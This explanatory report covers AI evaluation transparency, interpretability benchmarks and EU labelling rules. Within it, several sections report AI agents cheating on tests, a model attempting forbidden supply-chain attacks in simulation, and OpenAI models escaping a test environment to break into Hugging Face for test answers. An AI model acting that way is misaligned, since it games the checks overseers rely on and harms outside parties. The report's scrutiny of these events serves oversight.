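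The overlap between training data and tests is one of the weakest areas of current reporting. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that no company adequately disclosed the extent of this overlap. Anthropic spent about four pages on the subject in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, under the heading "Decontamination", so a company can discuss it at some length without publishing the data.

Models that work as agents can also find the answers during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, which means that the agent uses information the test's designers did not intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. NIST's reviewers confirmed by hand each case they reported but warned that their tool could have missed others. AISI, which uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, likewise calls its figures lower bounds.

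Cheating by a model can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when it discarded them. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, which is beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but it published them all, so readers could see how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

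### STREAM and the reports scored against it

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed a checklist for this kind of reporting, called STREAM. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, and the group consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 items fall into six categories:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test bears on, what result would establish or rule out a worrying ability, and one sample question with an answer.
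- **Construction and grading:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the marking criteria, and how well the graders agreed, whether they were people or models.
- **Elicitation**, meaning the effort to get the model's best performance: the version, the active safeguards, and the prompts and tools.
- **Performance:** the average or maximum score, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
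- **Baseline:** how human experts did and how the testers recruited them, or why a human comparison makes no sense.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, the evidence that would overturn it, a forecast for the near future, any notable disagreement, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

The last of these is unusual, and useful for the same reason as a timetable of outside testing. Surprisingly, though, none of the 28 items specifically covers train-test overlap. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by perfectly describing a badly designed test.

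*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three system cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 23 criteria instead of the full 28 because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. For 16 of the 23, at least one company had done at least part of what the standard requires, and for the other seven, none had. No card included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete description of what would prove its conclusions wrong.

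Individual tests scored lower than that combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The study also gave examples of how a missing detail changes the meaning of a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed modest progress. Adding the scores of human experts, as Reed and colleagues did, made the same data much more alarming, because the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

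OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, in an easier format where each question had a single correct choice. When the test's makers later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format did not show this improvement in a dangerous skill. This looks more like bad luck than evasion, because OpenAI disclosed the format and the makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's system card came out.

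Anthropic's example was a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, with no sample question, so a reader couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. The test also had so few questions that a score near 60% would be uncertain by about 16 points either way.

All three researchers helped write STREAM, and deciding whether a card meets a criterion takes some judgement. To limit bias, two of them usually scored each test separately before the group settled disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. The cards predate the standard, so the low marks don't show that anyone ignored it. But Reed and colleagues picked these companies because their reporting was among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry would presumably have done worse.

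### Who tests, and on what terms

A complete report from the developer is still the developer's own account. Outside testers have less reason to want a flattering result, but before a release they can test only what the developer gives them.

The terms of outside testing vary a great deal. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, METR had ten business days of access through an API, which let it send requests to the model without seeing its weights, and tested the model on five tasks. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, which METR lists as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, but in a case like this the outside evaluator mostly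 checks the developer's reasoning and accepts its measurements without verifying them.

Which version of a model was tested also matters. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the system card included a summary by METR of observations dated 23 September, from an earlier snapshot of the model. METR stated this plainly, but a customer who saw only that METR had tested the model would probably assume it had tested the released version.

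Outsiders find it harder to judge who controls publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for its system cards, and METR signed off on the final text. Testers have more freedom when models are already on the market. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results for public models in November, along with the methodology and robustness checks.

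OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, but *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published by the government body AISI, reported that the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI ran the tests before the model's release and published the results on 28 September, about three and a half weeks after the system card. It disclosed that the model's cyber safeguards were off, that every action was simulated and which models it used for comparison, and it linked to a technical report. These details let readers see that the result concerns what the model attempts when nothing blocks it, rather than what would happen in the finished product.

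Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, runs new releases on them and publishes every result, so it can't leave out embarrassing ones. In its test of cheating by agents, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst rate, 62.8%, and that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently an agent behaves in it, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of the jobs people give to agents. The difference between the two GPT-6.2 models is too small to matter, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is too far above theirs to be luck.

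Money and careers can also compromise a tester. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with the industry they assess. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), adds that AEF-1 does not catch pending job offers, and that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of another invitation. He goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured", since METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public.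 But he is right that evaluators may soften reports to be invited back, and disclosing donations does not fix that problem.

### Withholding detail without losing the check

The risk of misuse and the need to protect trade secrets are two of the usual reasons for withholding information. Both apply to tests too, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both. Another reason to withhold test questions is that future models may train on them if they leak, which would make the test worthless. Gray Swan keeps its own questions private for this reason, and the builders of interpretability benchmarks face the same choice. Reports may also omit details because staff write system cards in a hurry, on schedules set by product launches.

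The risk of leaking test questions and the lack of time to write reports are both fairly easy to address. Publishing one sample question, with the dangerous parts redacted if necessary, gives readers a good idea of a test without revealing the other questions. For those short of time, McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template, and many of the missing items, such as the number of questions, can be reported in one line.

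STREAM recommends that developers show dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. A private annex for a regulator would work in much the same way. It is fair to worry about whether reviewers can keep these details secret. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

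Anthropic and METR have taken the trusted-reviewer approach furthest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a report from February 2026 and draws on a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR had much deeper access later that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of the models.

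The deeper access changed what the public learned. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but concluded that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

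METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information and, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. But they still have to trust METR, which needs Anthropic's permission to conduct another assessment, while a regulator with a legal right to the same evidence would not need permission.

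## Disclosure after a model is released

A system card describes a model and its safeguards as they stood when testing ended. Within weeks, the developer may have retrained the model or adjusted a filter, and customers will have found uses for it that nobody tested. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. On 6 August, it gave ChatGPT users new versions of two models the card covered, Sol and Luna, but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex. Two different models were then called GPT-5.6 Sol, and someone who looked up the July card might be using the one it didn't describe.

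OpenAI handled this reasonably well. It published a second card the same day, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which distinguished the versions by month. The card also reported that in simulated conversations about self-harm, the new Sol did significantly worse than the model it was replacing. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad answers in online trials and promised to look into the discrepancy. A school deciding whether to let pupils use ChatGPT would want to know that result, which was not in the July card.

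Old cards don't provide a reliable history either. OpenAI warned that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its tests, graders and policies change. For the August comparisons, it used scores from the latest versions of its older models.

### What a developer should keep publishing

After release, outsiders need six kinds of information:

1. a dated change log covering the model, its safeguards and the card itself
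2. notice before the model's behaviour changes or the developer withdraws it
3. statistics on how many people use the model, where and for what
4. enforcement figures, such as how many accounts the developer banned and under which rule
5. misuse reports, which describe what the people behind some of those accounts were doing
6. incident reports, for when a model or the developer's own systems fail in a way that endangers others

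A change log takes almost no effort to keep. OpenAI added a line to the GPT-5.5 card saying that it had updated the page on 24 April 2026 with information about safeguards for business customers' direct access to the model. Readers can see from this line that the page changed, but they still have to find the new passage themselves. An entry such as "6 August: new Sol in ChatGPT, weaker on self-harm test, Codex unchanged" would be just as short and much more useful.

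Logs also get harder to follow as documents pile up. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna and another, dated 29 October, on Luna alone, so Luna customers had two new documents to read that month. A single page of running scores would help. OpenAI launched one, the Safety Evaluations Hub, to share results "on an ongoing basis" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). Such a page must show old scores next to new ones to preserve the history a change log is meant to provide.

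Unlike a log, notice is meant to give customers time to act. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one version needs to rerun its tests before the next one arrives, and needs longer if the developer is withdrawing the model. A document published on the day of the change, as the August card was, provides a record but leaves customers no time to test.

### Usage and enforcement figures

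Usage and its effects were among the most opaque subjects in the 2025 index by Wan and colleagues, although the index covers fairly basic facts, such as the amount of usage, its spread across countries, the split between consumers and businesses, and the five largest government contracts. For many of the most opaque subjects, the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

Without usage figures, which developers have, outsiders such as public health researchers can't turn a test result into an estimate of harm. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 touches on self-harm and the model handles 1% of those badly, there would be 1,000 bad conversations in a billion, but only ten in ten million.

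Enforcement figures are somewhat easier to find. OpenAI publishes reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and said it found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Readers can use the sample in calculations because it has a fixed period and a stated selection rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts, about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as malware.

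That percentage covers only the attackers Anthropic caught. Attackers whose requests looked like ordinary programming would be less likely to appear in the sample, so the share among all attackers could be higher or lower. The percentage also does not measure how common attackers are among Claude's users. Fuller enforcement figures would include the number of active accounts and the number of bans Anthropic reversed on appeal, since security researchers make many of the same requests as criminals.

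### Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026

Misuse reports provide details that enforcement totals lack. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, its latest Threat Intelligence Report after three in 2025. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation is somewhat different from the others because it most obviously harms Anthropic itself.

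One of the detailed case studies concerns an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia and labels GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic describes which parts of the work the group gave to AI, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, and reports that the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the automated workflows. It names the group's malware and notes that its attribution agrees with public reporting about a known Russian group, which gives readers at least one outside source to compare with its account.

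Anthropic wrote the report for other developers, who may recognise the same patterns on their own platforms, and for governments and civil society. Allison-Hope and Wallace also include cybersecurity teams in the audience and see the reports as evidence for policymaking. Anthropic also shared intelligence directly with authorities and industry partners when it thought this was appropriate, so the public report contains only part of what it disclosed.

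The report is much less useful for judging how common misuse is because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The report's introduction gives no total for the operations or accounts Anthropic disrupted, and no rate per million users. The period is also vague. Anthropic refers to "the past eight months" in the introduction and "the past six months" at the start of the cyber section, although it dates the cases in both from December to August. This would matter to anyone trying to work out whether misuse is rising, though hardly to a defender looking for malware.

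The selection of cases matters most for claims about trends. Anthropic writes that AI carried out or orchestrated most of the operations in the report, and presents this as part of a move towards autonomy. But an operation run largely by AI is the sort of novel case that its staff would choose to include. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the finding as a trend, with criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly using AI to run large parts of their attacks. A hand-picked set of cases is weak evidence for that trend, though it may well be real. Anthropic could easily fix this by adding a table to each report showing how many operations it disrupted in each area and how many of those it chose to describe.

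### OpenAI's incident of July 2026

Misuse reports describe what other people did with a developer's model. Incident reports are harder to write candidly because the failure is often the developer's own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test answers.

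The dates below come from OpenAI (2026), the post in which the company first disclosed its role, and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent, without naming OpenAI's models as the source | The public |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity, and staff connected it to the intrusion the next day | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
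| 21 July | OpenAI published preliminary findings and acknowledged that its models were responsible | The public; the maker of a flawed software product also heard from OpenAI |
| 28 July | OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on four other services | The public; OpenAI was notifying the services' owners |
| 29 July | OpenAI named the outside firms helping with its review | The public |
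| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own | The public |

OpenAI published its first findings only one day after making the connection, and labelled them preliminary. It dated each addition, so readers can see how the account changed. One important change concerned the more capable of the two models. On 21 July OpenAI had described it as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would eventually get it. A week later OpenAI explained that the model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.

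The August report made the first response look slower. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission about two months before the disclosure. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It blamed part of the delay on poor internal communication, because the people handling a related security problem in early July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

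The known damage also grew. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. It would be unfair to expect all this on the second day of an investigation, but the July post alone would have left outsiders with a much milder picture. An incident report therefore needs a promised follow-up, and OpenAI did promise and publish one. The report should also give separate dates for when anyone first saw a sign of trouble, when the company understood it, and when it told the people affected.

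California authorities concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI law, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

### Why incident counts don't compare companies

In the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. This raised the number of companies with publicly known incidents from one to three, but the models had not necessarily become more dangerous. The companies may have searched their records for similar cases, or decided that disclosure was easier after a competitor had gone first.

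Raw counts of misuse can be misleading. In an invented example, Company A has 100 million users and reports 800 cases of serious misuse, while Company B has 10 million users and reports 400. A reports twice as many cases, but B's rate is five times as high, at 40 per million users compared with 8. The rates can mislead too. If A detects 10% of its misuse and B detects 50%, the true totals are 8,000 and 800, or 80 per million users at both companies. B's reported rate is then higher only because B detects a larger share of its misuse, and nobody outside either company knows the detection rates.

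Incident counts also depend on what is counted. OpenAI's July case is one incident if counted by investigation, but five if counted by outside service. Some companies may also publish near misses that others would record only internally. Ranking companies by number of incidents would therefore make those that look hardest and disclose most appear worse. Comparing how companies handled similar events is more informative: who detected the problem, how long the company took to tell those affected, and whether anyone independent checked the account.

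### Telling users

Most people affected by an AI system will never read an incident report, so they need to be told directly, at the time, whether they are talking to a machine, whether a picture is real, or why a bank turned them down. The European Union's AI Act now requires some of these disclosures. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work.

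| Duty | Who must do it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or altered audio, images, video and text | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
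| Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

These dates include the four extra months that the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave older systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the main rules applied. Companies had just 13 days to study the official guidance, which the European Commission released on 20 July with *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

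The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a chatbot must identify itself as AI from the start of the first conversation. A machine-readable mark lets software detect generated content, but a person watching a fake video won't notice it, so the deployer must add a label that people can see or hear without special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

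The exceptions are wide, and source code needs no mark at all. Text needs no label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it, though a spell-check doesn't count as review. The labelling duty also doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, such as, in the Commission's example, someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. In that case the provider's hidden mark may be the only warning, and it will help viewers only if the platform checks for it.

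Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes certain decisions about them based on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for assessing creditworthiness. The Omnibus did not amend the article, whose start date was 2 August 2026, but it postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. A person refused a loan before then may therefore struggle to use the right. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet that standard by disclosing that a model's credit score led to the refusal and that missed payments weighed heavily in the decision, even if no one had examined how the model computed the score.

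## Building an interpretability benchmark

A bank that wants to know how its model computes a credit score needs an interpretability method and a reason to trust the result. Such methods are hard to test because nobody has a correct description of a trained model's internals to check the results against. When Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, for example, they had no reference list to compare theirs with.

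Benchmark builders can get ground truth by making a network whose workings they already know. They can also use an ordinary network and accept knowing less about it, such as only how its output should change after a particular intervention. Networks whose workings are more fully known tend to be less like the ones people use.

### Networks with known workings

The surest way to know what a network computes is to write the program yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. The compiler turns operations that act on each position in the text separately into MLPs, and those that gather information from several positions into attention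 heads. It gives every variable its own place in the activations and stacks the parts so that each can read the results it needs.

One sample program, compiled into a network, computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter "x". Given "x a c x", an MLP marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The network keeps 14 numbers at each position, and one of them holds the mark, so an interpretability method that places the mark somewhere else is wrong.

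Compiled networks differ from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and no two variables share space, whereas trained networks seem to fit many features into overlapping activations. Lindner and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by training compiled networks to do the same work with fewer numbers. A compressed network for sorting stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be a match. It apparently stored each item's target position differently, so the program it was compiled from no longer described exactly how it sorted. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

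Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* by training networks to follow a known circuit instead of compiling them. They assign each step of a program to particular parts of a new network. During training, they run the program on two inputs and replace the value of one step in the first run with its value from the second. They do the same in the network with the same inputs, swapping the values of the parts assigned to that step. They then adjust the network's weights to reduce any difference between the two outputs.

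An earlier version of this technique did not constrain the parts of the network with no assigned step, and they ended up doing some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the activations of those parts and penalised the network if its output changed. The benchmark now has 86 small networks. In the example the researchers plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

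InterpBench compared methods for finding circuits on 16 of its networks. One method, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them, while another, Subnetwork Probing, learns which parts of a network it can switch off. The two had performed about equally well in an earlier comparison that relied mostly on circuits people had worked out by hand. On the 16 known circuits, ACDC was clearly better. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in 10,000.

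Each network runs a single small algorithm, so ACDC's lead may not carry over to a language model. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large ones. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. The networks had very small gradients (a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a given part), possibly because the training was so strict. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, so it may have done worse than ACDC partly because they were so small, and it could do better on an ordinary network.

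### Ordinary models with partly known answers

A benchmark for a real language model usually can't rely on a known circuit. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) relies instead on knowing what should happen to the output. It uses Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta that can complete sentences about a city's continent, language and other attributes.

Suppose a method claims to have found the feature that represents a city's continent. The researchers run "Paris is in the continent of" and replace that feature's value with the one from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". They make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the feature contains more than the continent. With *Cause* as the share of cases in which the target fact changes correctly and *Isolate* as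 the share in which other facts stay the same, the score is

½ (*Cause* + *Isolate*)

The best method scored 60.1% on cities and other entities that were not in its training data. Sparse autoencoders scored 48.6%, and replacing the entire activation scored 40.5%. Huang and colleagues developed the winning method themselves and trained it on the same two goals that the score combines, so its win is unsurprising. Its score is also a modest success, because a method that changed nothing would score about 50%, with 100% for isolation and almost 0% for cause.

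RAVEL tests interpretability methods on a real model, but nobody knows the highest score a method could achieve on it. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble separating a city's country from its language. The methods may be too weak, or the model may not represent the two facts separately.

Another option is to plant a behaviour through training. Lindner and colleagues mention earlier experiments that made the backgrounds of training images correlate with the labels. A classifier can then learn to rely on the background, and a good explanation method should reveal this reliance. AuditBench applies the same idea to language models with hidden behaviours.

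When a benchmark's builders plant a behaviour in a model, they know what the behaviour is but not which attention heads or MLPs carry it out. They can therefore check whether an interpretability method finds the behaviour, but not whether it explains the mechanism correctly. A planted behaviour may also be easier or harder to find than one that arose during ordinary training.

### Proxies and human judgement

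A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, and nobody knows what the right set would be. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore measured several qualities that good features ought to have. These are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for something that nobody can measure directly:

- **Sparse probing** tests whether a handful of features is enough to recognise a concept, such as whether a text is about sport.
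- **Automated interpretability** has a language model describe a feature and then tests how well the description predicts where the feature is active.
- **Unlearning** tests whether suppressing certain features removes a chosen body of knowledge from the model.
- **Feature absorption** looks for a fault in which a general feature stays silent because a narrower one has taken over some of its cases.

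The suite also includes a version of RAVEL. Proxies let researchers compare autoencoders on ordinary language models without knowing any circuit, but a high score doesn't show that the model itself uses the features. Gupta and colleagues point out that features can make sense to people and reconstruct most of the activations without being natural units of the network's computation. By May 2026, researchers were also studying the measures themselves, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

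Human judgement is the remaining source of ground truth. A researcher studies a model by hand and publishes a circuit, and others then score automated methods by how much of it they recover. Researchers have used the indirect object identification circuit this way. An expert can notice things that no scoring rule covers, but the work takes a lot of labour and the answer may be wrong or incomplete. If the expert missed an attention head that matters, an automated method that finds it loses points for including it.

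### From a claim to a set of sentences

The builders of a benchmark have to decide which claim they are testing before they write any test data, because different claims need different data. Someone studying the Mary and John sentences might claim to have found the parts of the model that choose the right name, or the place where the model stores which person is giving the apple. MIB (Mueller et al.) tests both kinds of claim in separate tracks.

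The model also has to be able to do the task, because otherwise there is no successful computation to find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB that paired a model with a task only if the model was at least 75% accurate on it. GPT-2 small qualifies for the indirect object task, where it writes the right name 92% of the time, but not for simple multiple-choice questions about colours, where its accuracy is 6%.

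The threshold depends on how the builders measure success. Llama 3.1 8B writes the right name in only 71% of the indirect object sentences, but it stays in that part of the benchmark, presumably because it does better when it only has to rank the right name above the wrong one. That ranking is closer to what the circuit score measures.

Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 sentences from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Some of this material came from Wang and colleagues' original data, and some came from ChatGPT, whose output the researchers checked by hand. One sentence opens with Nick and John spending time at a car dealership and breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to", so the right answer is "John".

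Every name had to be a single token in all the models, because the score compares a model's preference for one next token with its preference for another. If one model split "John" into two tokens, its score would not be comparable with the other models' scores. The researchers checked each name by putting it after "I am" and running the phrase through every model's tokenizer.

### Choosing the partner sentence

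Each sentence needs a counterfactual, a changed version that supplies the replacement activations. Mueller and colleagues wrote eight counterfactuals for every sentence. The table shows four of them, with the names in order of appearance. In the original sentence, the order is Nick, John, Nick.

| Names in the partner | Right answer | Change from the original | What a replacement can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
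| Nick, John, Bob | None | No name occurs twice | Parts that use the repetition to choose a name |
| Max, Fred, Max | Fred | New names in the same pattern | Parts that carry the names themselves |
| John, Nick, Nick | John | Nick is still the giver but comes second in the opening | Parts that track the giver's position |
| John, Nick, John | Nick | John is now the giver but still comes first | Parts that track the giver's name |

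Suppose a head records only whether the giver came first or second in the opening clause. If the partner prompt uses the names in the order Max, Fred, Max, the head's activation is the same in both runs, so replacing it changes nothing and the head looks irrelevant.

When the partner is John, Nick, Nick, the replacement signals to the rest of the model that the giver came second. John comes second in the original sentence, so a model that relies on this head should now treat John as the giver and answer "Nick". The right answer to both sentences is "John", so the changed answer is good evidence that the head carries the giver's position. A researcher who tried only the Max and Fred partner would have concluded that the head did nothing.

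Mueller and colleagues use the Bob partner to find circuits and the reordered partners to locate variables such as the giver's position. They fix the partners in the published data because teams that chose their own could be testing different things, which would make their scores incomparable.

### Splits, baselines and submissions

The 40,000 sentences are divided into four sets. Researchers use the training set to look for a circuit, the validation set to adjust their method's settings and the public test set to check progress. Only the organisers hold the private test set, which uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data. A method that has picked out heads that respond to particular names, rather than the heads that do the task, should score lower on the private set. Mueller and colleagues describe generating 10,000 sentences for each set, but Arad and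 colleagues list only 1,000 in each of the two test sets.

Keeping test sentences secret also limits the effect of repeated attempts. A team that tries 100 versions of its method on a public test and reports the best one has probably benefited from luck, and some of that advantage should disappear on sentences the team has never seen.

Benchmark builders have to choose what to hold out of the training data, because a method can work on one kind of new input and fail on another. Huang and colleagues split RAVEL in two ways. One split tests new entities in familiar sentence templates, and the other tests familiar entities in new templates. The best method scored 65.6% on new templates, about five points more than on new entities.

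A benchmark also needs a baseline that involves no skill. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues give every connection in the model a random importance score, build circuits from the highest-scoring connections and average the results of three such attempts. A method that can't beat this average has found nothing. Sometimes one baseline isn't enough. In RAVEL, replacing the whole activation is a sensible baseline, but leaving everything unchanged is also worth including because it would score higher under the formula.

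A fixed submission format stops teams from reporting only the conditions, such as circuit size, under which their method looks best. In the competition, a team submitted nine circuits for each pair of model and task, with size limits from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or one file of importance scores from which the organisers built all nine. For MIB's track on variables, a submission consists of a location in the model and the function that turns activations there into features.

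Publishing data and code lets other researchers check results and reuse the work. Gupta and colleagues released their networks and training code under open licences. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues used the same method to train a network with a known indirect object circuit. The training took 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor. MIB's data and code are also public, apart from the private test set.

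### Who builds and maintains them

University researchers do much of this work. RAVEL came mainly from Stanford and Tel Aviv University, and Mueller and colleagues were 23 researchers, mostly at universities in the United States, Europe and Israel. Tracr came from a company, and InterpBench came from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.

The field is small, so the same researchers work on several benchmarks. Gupta and Arcuschin from InterpBench and Huang and Geiger from RAVEL also worked on MIB. This overlap spreads expertise, but it often lets people who invent methods help design the tests that rank those methods. A private test set doesn't remove this conflict of interest, since the designers still choose the tasks and the scoring rule.

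Maintaining a benchmark takes more effort than releasing it. Anyone can download InterpBench's networks as long as the files stay online, but a private test set is useful only while somebody runs submissions on it. SAEBench credits particular contributors with building and maintaining its infrastructure, and one of them built a results browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. MIB's leaderboard stayed open after the 2025 competition, which had received ten methods from four teams. With so few entrants, first place means beating a few rivals and the organisers' baselines.

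Benchmark builders are gradually covering more kinds of tasks. MIB's track on variables has added RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities, and AuditBench covers planted behaviours. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging interpretability claims along five dimensions, but they list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

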